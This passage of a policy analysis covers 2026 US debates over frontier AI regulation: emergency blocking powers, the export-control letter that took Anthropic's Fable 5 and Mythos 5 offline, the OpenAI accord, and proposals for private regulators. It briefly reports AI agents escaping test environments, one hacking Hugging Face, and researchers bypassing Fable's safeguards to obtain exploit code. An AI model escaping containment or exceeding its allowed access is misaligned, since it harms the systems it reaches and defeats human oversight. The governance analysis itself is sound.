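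Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it addresses models that escape containment and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. These additions are significant after a summer in which agents escaped from their test environments. A combined bill could keep them and still license evaluators.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the criticism in October, in remarks quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft bill was a starting point for discussion and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He defended preemption as part of a trade in which states give up some powers in return for a stronger national standard, and cited the federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices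 as precedents. He promised to revise the wording so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz answered that the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify the trade. Cimino had himself said that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard", which supports Mowshowitz's objection. The draft was hard to describe that way, because it let evaluators certify themselves and gave officials no power to set standards.

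### Who should be able to stop a model

The sharpest disagreement is over emergencies. To block a model, Anthropic's draft required the Commerce Department to prove in federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. It also had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court did not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought blocking a model in court would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

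Cimino defended involving a court because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, given its earlier conflict with the government over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days, the company would lose about $8 billion at its recent rate of revenue before any court could consider whether the order was justified. An official could also win an unrelated concession by privately threatening an order without issuing it, which would leave no written finding for a judge to examine.

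Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously, especially the abuse of threats, but thinks the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. A company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales, but a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He also rejects Cimino's comparison with emergencies in occupational safety, which involve ordinary amounts of danger. He notes that even in those emergencies, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

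His last point shows that a requirement to go to court need not cause much delay, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the law sets a workable test. The main defects of Anthropic's draft were the heavy burden of proof and the one-sided list of harms, and Congress could correct both without giving the Secretary sole control. Alternatively, Congress could let the Secretary act alone but allow the developer to challenge a provisional order in court within a few days. The FRONTIER Act's ban on early judicial review is hard to justify when the official who issued the order also decides the first appeal.

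Distrust of the executive is not a good argument for leaving the law as it is. Without a statutory procedure, officials can still use whatever powers they have, as they did against Claude Fable 5, with no deadline or published criteria for lifting the restriction. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to state the reasons for an order and to notify Congress within three days. The Act does less to protect the public from an executive that is too friendly to developers. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who writes the rules and licenses the IVOs, and nobody could force the Secretary to issue an emergency order.

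Since October, Anthropic has moved towards its critics. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, renewed his call in early December for federal rules on all frontier developers, and that his proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Days later, he conceded that the preemption clause in the leaked draft had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reproduces his reply to a critic. He now wants mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to delay or block dangerous releases. He also wants federal law to act mainly as a floor for the states.

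The FRONTIER Act does not meet that last condition, so Anthropic would have to ask the bill's sponsors to rewrite the preemption clause. The sponsors may find it difficult to agree, because a bill that left states free to go further could lose votes in Congress. Cimino warned in October that some members have "deep reservations" about passing any AI law that does not also limit regulation.

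## Control by executive order and voluntary accord

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch was already deciding who could use new frontier models and when. It had no statute written for the purpose and relied on a voluntary scheme set up by executive order, a private letter to one company, a request to another, and an accord with six.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What companies had to do | Whether they could appeal |
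|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: executive order | The president's authority over federal agencies | Nothing, but they could offer officials early access to models | The order gives companies no enforceable rights |
| 12 June: letter to Anthropic | Export-control law | Obtain a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Only on narrow grounds |
| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | None; two White House offices made a request | Start with about 20 approved companies | There was no order to challenge |
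| 29 September: accord with six companies | None; the companies made voluntary commitments | Set up controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | There was no order to challenge |

### A voluntary scheme with a classified test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Donald Trump planned to sign an AI security order on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a later version on 2 June without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026).

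The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme with four parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building will qualify.
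3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from basing a licence requirement on section 3, but it protects developers less than it seems to, because section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls that followed ten days later a stark contradiction of the order. The controls probably complied with the order's text, although they went against its spirit.

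The agencies reportedly finished the scheme in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models it covers or who has seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them.

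The government learned of their report, and at 5:21pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power in the Export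 Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both legal grounds were weak. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

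A court might therefore have struck the letter down, but getting a ruling was difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers are left with narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit. The department withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful, and officials could try the same theory again.

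Anthropic negotiated instead, and on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

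Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, supply computing power for government research, and help develop a common voluntary standard. These are substantial duties, and Anthropic accepted them during a negotiation that began while its best product was off the market. OpenAI also made its promises to two attorneys general under pressure, but those promises are in a public contract that a judge can enforce.

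It is doubtful that the danger justified the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge, but the government offered little to counter its account. The Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

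### A request that OpenAI accepted

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

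OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's case. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials beforehand and may have shared their concerns. But Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's product off the market. A request made in those circumstances is hard to refuse, and it is harder to challenge than an order because a judge has no decision to review.

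### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

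The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company must now form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards. Companies face no penalty for missing a date, as *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

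The accord is much faster than legislation, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But Illinois will be able to sue a company that refuses an audit.

Companies may still honor the accord, because they have seen what the administration can do to a developer that worries it. If so, they will be complying out of fear of the government's other powers, which doesn't help them judge how thorough an audit has to be.

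### Licensing without published criteria

A licensing law normally specifies who needs a licence, what an applicant must show, how quickly officials must decide, and where a rejected applicant can appeal. By the end of June, two leading developers had needed government approval to offer their newest models widely, but officials had published no such rules.

Dean Ball, who had earlier argued alongside Ramakrishnan for regulating developers instead of models, had predicted this when Trump signed the June order. He had worked on AI strategy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He thought even the officials did not know what safety standard would satisfy them, so they would refuse every general release until they had one. He doubted they could write a good one soon. They had dismissed the new head of the government's AI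 testing centre within days of hiring him, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the crisis.

Delay is expensive because, as Ball explains, a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable were about 16% of it. Ball also warns that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American developers can sell to the whole world. A government that limited each new model to a hundred approved customers would undermine that assumption.

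The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result a "licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress largely agrees. The Center also worries about political abuse. Officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of approval. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing regime for model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

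Some critics think such abuse has already happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June letter may have been meant to punish Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. Publishing the letter and the evidence behind it would have helped settle the question.

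### The case for executive discretion

The administration's methods have advantages. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. Secrecy can also be sensible. Attackers might have learned the Amazon technique from a public description, and a developer that knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark could train a model to score below the threshold. Officials could adjust their demands as they learned more, first readmitting selected users of Mythos 5 and then lifting the controls altogether. Ball himself thinks that a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September.

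Several critics accept part of this case. Ball considers the security concerns legitimate, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark is a better foundation for reviewing models than President Joe Biden's 2023 order provided, but that a workable system would have to be mandatory.

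But these advantages justify less discretion than the administration has taken. An emergency law can let officials act first and explain within days, as the FRONTIER Act would. The law can keep the contents of a test secret while making public who decides, by what deadline and on what general grounds. Judges can examine classified evidence in private. Flexibility is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but it does not justify leaving a company without an effective way to contest a mistake.

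### Why a developer might want a statute

Anthropic's experience in June suggests that the absence of a statute does not leave companies free, although critics of regulation often assume it does. Anthropic's trust and board could govern the company's own decisions, but a charter binds only the company and the people who run it, so it gave Anthropic no defence against the Commerce Department. A statute can also bind officials, by requiring them to meet a published test, give reasons, decide by a deadline, treat competitors alike and defend their decision in court.

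On the day it lost access to its own models, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally". By late June, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Ball compares them to cryptocurrency companies, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration used its powers against them.

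This weakens the argument that statutory duties would deter investors. They can estimate the cost of an annual audit far more easily than the chance that a government letter will force a company to withdraw its best product without warning.

The June letter relied on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but Congress had written it with other technologies in mind. A new law would protect developers only if it also stopped officials from using older powers to avoid its safeguards. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override to apply whichever power the government uses.

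Some developers may prefer the current arrangement to a statute. In an article for Just Security, the law professor J. Benton Heath suggests looking at how the June order empowers both industry and the White House, rather than how it restricts industry. A company on good terms with the administration might win quick approval, help choose which partners get early access, and avoid the public duties that a statute would impose. Statutory protection matters most to companies that have lost the administration's favour, though no company can be sure of keeping it.

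Discretion also lets officials ignore a dangerous model, and developers have little reason of their own to fix that. Anthropic's October draft bill, for example, was much stronger on judicial review than on standards for evaluators. Developers who want protection from the government therefore have reason to support legislation with clear procedures and judicial review, but not necessarily with demanding safety standards.

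## Private oversight backed by law

The improvised restrictions of June 2026 drew attention to a compromise between statutes and self-regulation, in which private experts oversee frontier developers and the law gives the experts' decisions force. By mid-July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body and the Trump administration was considering one, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

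In a March 2024 article in the online magazine ProMarket, Tallarita urged AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do and to give outsiders the power to enforce the companies' missions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose among competing private regulators. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes requiring all developers to join one industry body. Stavros Gadinis wants courts to review how a board makes its safety policy.

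| | Ball: private regulators | Thomas: industry body | Gadinis: court review | Tallarita: outside enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Private bodies with government licences | The body, with a government supervisor's approval | Each company | Each company |
| Why a company would take part | Protection from some lawsuits | Membership is compulsory | Directors who ignore the process could lose in court | To show that its mission is genuine |
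| Who checks the checker | A government commission | The supervisor and federal courts | A board committee checks managers; courts check the board | Not specified |
| What happens on a breach | The company loses its protection | Extra tests, fines, suspension of a model or a ban on operating | Not specified | Depends on the powers the company grants |

The proposals are easiest to compare using a single case. Suppose a developer's safety staff warn in writing that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. The directors, none of whom has a conflict of interest, read the warning, take outside advice and approve the release for 1 March. In May a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital. Under current law, the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors. The hospital could sue the company for negligence, but nobody knows how much care a court would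 expect of a frontier developer.

### Private regulators that developers choose

Ball's incentive for joining comes from tort law, under which injured people can claim compensation. His scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts, which licenses private regulators.
2. A developer may choose one of these regulators, which audits it every year against published safety standards.
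3. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that someone else causes by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its regulator withdraws the certificate.
5. If a regulator is itself negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence. All its clients then lose their protection.

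Ball compares frontier models to the telephone and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers need similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in almost any way. Otherwise, he fears, juries with no expertise will write the first safety standards. The comparison is limited because a power company cannot tell what a criminal is doing with its electricity, whereas a developer can often detect dangerous requests and train its model to refuse them. Ball agrees that developers should do this and relies on the private regulators to ensure it.

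He prefers private regulators to a government agency partly because Congress may not pay for a good one. Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls. He also expects that lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens would lobby a single powerful agency for rules that slow the technology down.

In the hospital case, the private regulator could withdraw the developer's certificate if the release broke its standards. It could not block the release, and it might not learn of the staff's warning until the next annual audit unless it monitored the company continuously. After the attack in May, the hospital could sue, but it would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Proving ordinary carelessness might be enough against a developer without a certificate. Under Ball's proposal, victims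 would give up some of their existing rights in exchange for better precautions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how strict the private regulators are. The written warning would be the hospital's best evidence, which gives managers a reason to discourage staff from putting such warnings in writing.

The protection would apply only when a user misuses a model. If a model escaped during a test and damaged another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the victim could still sue. Ball would also accept a version that gives full protection only when the damage is below a set amount, such as $500 million.

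The scheme requires a change in tort law, which is mostly state law. A state could change its own law, but a developer protected there could still face claims in another state, so Ball would prefer Congress to act. How many developers joined would depend on how much they feared lawsuits. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If the bill passed, Ball's protection would be more valuable to developers.

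The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of competing licensed verifiers but makes the largest developers use them. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, promotes the idea and welcomed the bill. It also asked for more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

### A compulsory body on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms have to join it to trade securities, and their fees fund most of its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and approves its rules. Americans call such a body a self-regulatory organization.

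*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an equivalent of FINRA for frontier AI so that no developer falls behind its rivals by spending longer on safety. Technical staff, some earning about $1 million a year, would draft the rules, and enforcement staff would test models, including those a developer uses only internally. A government supervisor would approve each rule. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

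Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same salaries and speed as the private body, but says it never has. He also wants the private body to have some independence from the White House. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under Thomas's plan, only the private body's own board could remove its members.

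Hassabis's version would be less strict at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would initially volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Models would have to go through this process to be sold in the United States only once the process had been shown to work.

Thomas's oversight body could act before the release on 1 March. If the model scored above a set level on a test of hacking ability, the developer would have to complete further tests, and poor results would mean more safeguards or no release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. The supervisor could take the developer to court if the body did nothing.

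The case is harder if the model passes every test and the staff still object. Each developer would have safety officers who sit on a cross-company committee and can warn the body's board directly. The body could update a test immediately, and the supervisor could later reverse the change, but a substantially new rule would take months. So the staff could alert someone with real power, but that person might have no rule to apply.

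The power to block a release also creates a legal risk, because courts let private bodies regulate others only if public officials keep the final say. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court found, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. A developer could make a similar argument if the AI body suspended its main product. Requiring the supervisor to approve each suspension first would address that argument, but the private body would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive. Congress moved in this direction in finance in 1975, when it gave the SEC much more control over stock exchanges, which the 1934 law had left largely to govern themselves.

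Cato would therefore have several specialised private bodies develop tests and carry out audits, each under an existing federal agency. The agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. In the hospital case, a cybersecurity body could recommend a delay and the federal cybersecurity agency would decide. This arrangement is probably easier to defend in court, but it would work badly for a model dangerous in several ways at once.

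Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects more fundamentally that only officers appointed as the Constitution requires may enforce federal law, which he argues would make FINRA itself unconstitutional. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument to a court. FINRA is still operating, so for now his objection is a reason to draft the law carefully rather than abandon private oversight.

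Thomas's plan needs an act of Congress to create the supervisor, compel developers to join, make the rules binding, and exempt cooperation on safety from competition law. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from those that follow its standards. In early September, the administration was reportedly still considering a FINRA-style body (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the voluntary accord Trump signed later that month lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

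### Courts that review how a board decided

Gadinis would let companies decide the content of their safety policies. In his article for Fortune, he proposes a "social business judgment standard" with three parts. A company would set its policy through a documented process, with expert input, named decision-makers and written reasons. Senior officers would be responsible for carrying out the policy when a model crosses a threshold. The company would then audit its own compliance and report to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act. Judges would review whether the board had taken safety seriously, as they already review whether a board has taken the sale of a company seriously, without having to decide how safe a model should be.

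In the hospital case, the directors would probably win. They read the warning and took advice, so they would only need to have recorded why they rejected it. Their defense would be weaker if a manager had kept the warning from them, or if they had departed from their own policy without explanation. The article does not specify who could sue or what a court could order. Under existing law, the plaintiff would normally be a stockholder, and the case would usually come months after the release. A stockholder could seek an injunction before 1 March only if they learned of the dispute in time.

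This is a modest check, and by design it does nothing about a careful board that makes a terrible decision. It would still change what happens inside a company, because a manager who knows a judge may read the file has a reason to pass on a warning, and directors who have to write down their reasons may find they don't have good ones. The danger is that lawyers turn the process into a routine and every file looks equally thorough.

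Delaware's courts could develop much of this standard without new legislation. They already hold that directors act in bad faith if they make no effort to monitor their company's most important risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Gadinis's standard would require more than having such a system. In a public benefit corporation, courts could start from section 365(b), which protects only "informed" decisions, and rule that a board is not informed until it has considered its safety staff's objections. But courts cannot easily extend the right to sue to the hospital or the public, so a legislature would have to do that.

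### Outsiders with a reason to enforce the mission

Tallarita argues that a donor's contract can forbid specific transactions, such as licensing technology to a for-profit company, but cannot specify whom to hire as chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue in a situation nobody foresaw. Directors must keep that discretion, so an outsider must monitor them. Tallarita wants this outsider to have both the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to do so. He takes the idea from James Madison, who wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

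He does not design a specific mechanism, and calls the problem "perhaps insoluble even". One possibility is a contract that lets an independent safety organisation sue the developer for breaking a promise and rewards the organisation if it wins. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general partly does this, since it lets an outsider enforce promises, but the attorney general earns nothing by enforcing them. Elon Musk was ambitious enough to challenge Sam Altman, but he sued too late.

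Suppose the developer in the hospital case had promised the safety organisation that it would never release a model while a serious staff objection was unresolved. The organisation could then sue for breach of contract, and could ask a court to stop the release if it knew about the objection in time, but it probably would not. Tallarita wants developers to disclose their ownership, executive pay, accounts, major contracts and dealings with insiders, as listed companies do. These disclosures would not reveal an argument among the staff in February, though they would be more useful for spotting a director with a financial interest in the release. For the organisation to learn of the objection, the company would also have to disclose safety disputes, or at least report them to the organisation in confidence.

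Tallarita addressed his ideas to companies, which could adopt them voluntarily while policymakers worked out how to act. But the developers that most need an outside enforcer are the least likely to appoint one. To cover every developer, Congress would have to extend the disclosure duties of listed companies to unlisted ones, and a legislature would have to let people other than large stockholders sue. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

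### Capture and competition between auditors

Private overseers may come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. The usual example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many highly rated securities turned out to be worth very little. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. It adds that evaluators today see a model only if the developer lets them, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get to see the next model.

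Competition can make capture worse. If one auditor needs three months and another promises two weeks, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor, warns that careless firms can undercut careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but the problem they describe is real, and it is urgent because the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors is weeks away.

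Ball's answer is collective punishment. If a lenient regulator loses its licence over one client's disaster, every other client loses its protection from lawsuits too, so careful developers should avoid lenient regulators. Thomas replies that this pressure depends on how many clients a regulator has, and Ball also wants small regulators for niche products, where few companies would suffer for one another's mistakes. But if one regulator certified four of the five leading developers, the commission could punish the guilty developer only by exposing the other three to lawsuits, and it might well decide not to. Ball also leaves open whether those three could regain their protection by moving to another regulator the next day, which would make the threat weak. Under his more conventional safeguards, regulators' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and the law could limit how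 many of them come from the industry.

A single compulsory body would prevent developers from choosing a more lenient one, but anyone who captured it would control the whole system of private oversight. Thomas would give independent members two or three more seats on its board than the industry has. He would also fund it through a charge on suppliers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold money. Developers would want the body to investigate their rivals, and the supervisor could step in if it did not. These protections are sensible, but Thomas would undermine them by requiring each new independent member to win the support of a majority of the industry's members as well as a majority of the independent ones. He wants independents whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. Congress could drop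 this veto and keep the rest of his design.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests separating the funding instead. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means. The evaluator would then have to apply a standard that the developer had not paid for, though a developer could still favour a lenient evaluator.

Gadinis's standard is more exposed to capture than either of these schemes, because the company audits itself and its own board chooses the committee that receives the results. Tallarita's outside enforcer is less exposed if it earns money by proving a breach instead of keeping a client, but it may sue too readily or be a competitor hiding its identity.

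Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Ball's and Thomas's designs support this view because both depend on a public body. Ball's commission has to be willing to revoke a licence, and Thomas's supervisor has to be willing to overrule the industry. Both bodies would be open to the same political pressure and shortage of expertise that led Ball and Thomas to look for private overseers. Their task would be smaller than regulating developers directly, so a small, competent office might manage it, but Congress would still have to fund that office and let it make decisions that provoke opposition.

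## Whether developers must be free to raise capital

Audits, licences and court review take developers time or money. Defenders of private governance reply that a law that discourages investors would leave careful developers unable to compete, and OpenAI has made this argument most fully. When it created its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that balanced raising capital with serving its mission. Five years later it planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2024) pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were putting into AI and wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure did not let directors directly consider the interests of the people who would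 finance the mission.

The argument has four premises:

1. Safety work requires access to the most capable models.
2. Building such models takes more capital than donors can supply.
3. Investors will not supply that capital if someone restricts their control or their returns.
4. Legal duties on developers would impose such restrictions.

The evidence is overwhelming for donors but mixed for investors, and most of the duties legislators have proposed would not affect investors' rights.

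### Whether safety work has to happen at the frontier

OpenAI says that releasing its first product in 2020 taught it "how different real-world safety is from what we expected in the lab". Some dangers also appear only in very capable models. A weaker model probably could not have hacked Hugging Face, so researchers who studied only weaker models might never have seen an agent do so.

But a researcher can have access to a model without building it. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic then trained the filter that blocked their technique, which outsiders could not have done. So outsiders can find many faults, but the developer usually has to fix them. Outsiders currently need the developer's permission to look. A law could give them a right of access, which would cost far less than founding another frontier developer.

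OpenAI also argues that a leading company influences the others. In 2024 it credited its own progress with encouraging competition and new safety work elsewhere. But competition has also made caution harder, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it could not keep it alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a business built on using AI to develop better AI, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that approach fails. Much of the money raised for such a plan will pay for faster progress, which creates more safety work.

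The best reply is that somebody will build frontier models anyway, so careful companies should be among them. This is a good reason to want careful developers to have enough money, but it is an equally good reason to put duties on careless ones, because a careful company's charter cannot bind them.

### What donors could not pay for

OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk suggested announcing $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. The nonprofit collected $137 million in cash, along with computing credits and discounts. By early 2017, its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. In 2019, they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion in total, about 73 times what donors had given in cash.

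Even that estimate was far too low. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called Microsoft's first $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what the work would require. In a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme (STVP, 2024), a speaker from OpenAI said that remaining a nonprofit until the mission was complete would in some ways be preferable, but that the cost of data centres ruled this out.

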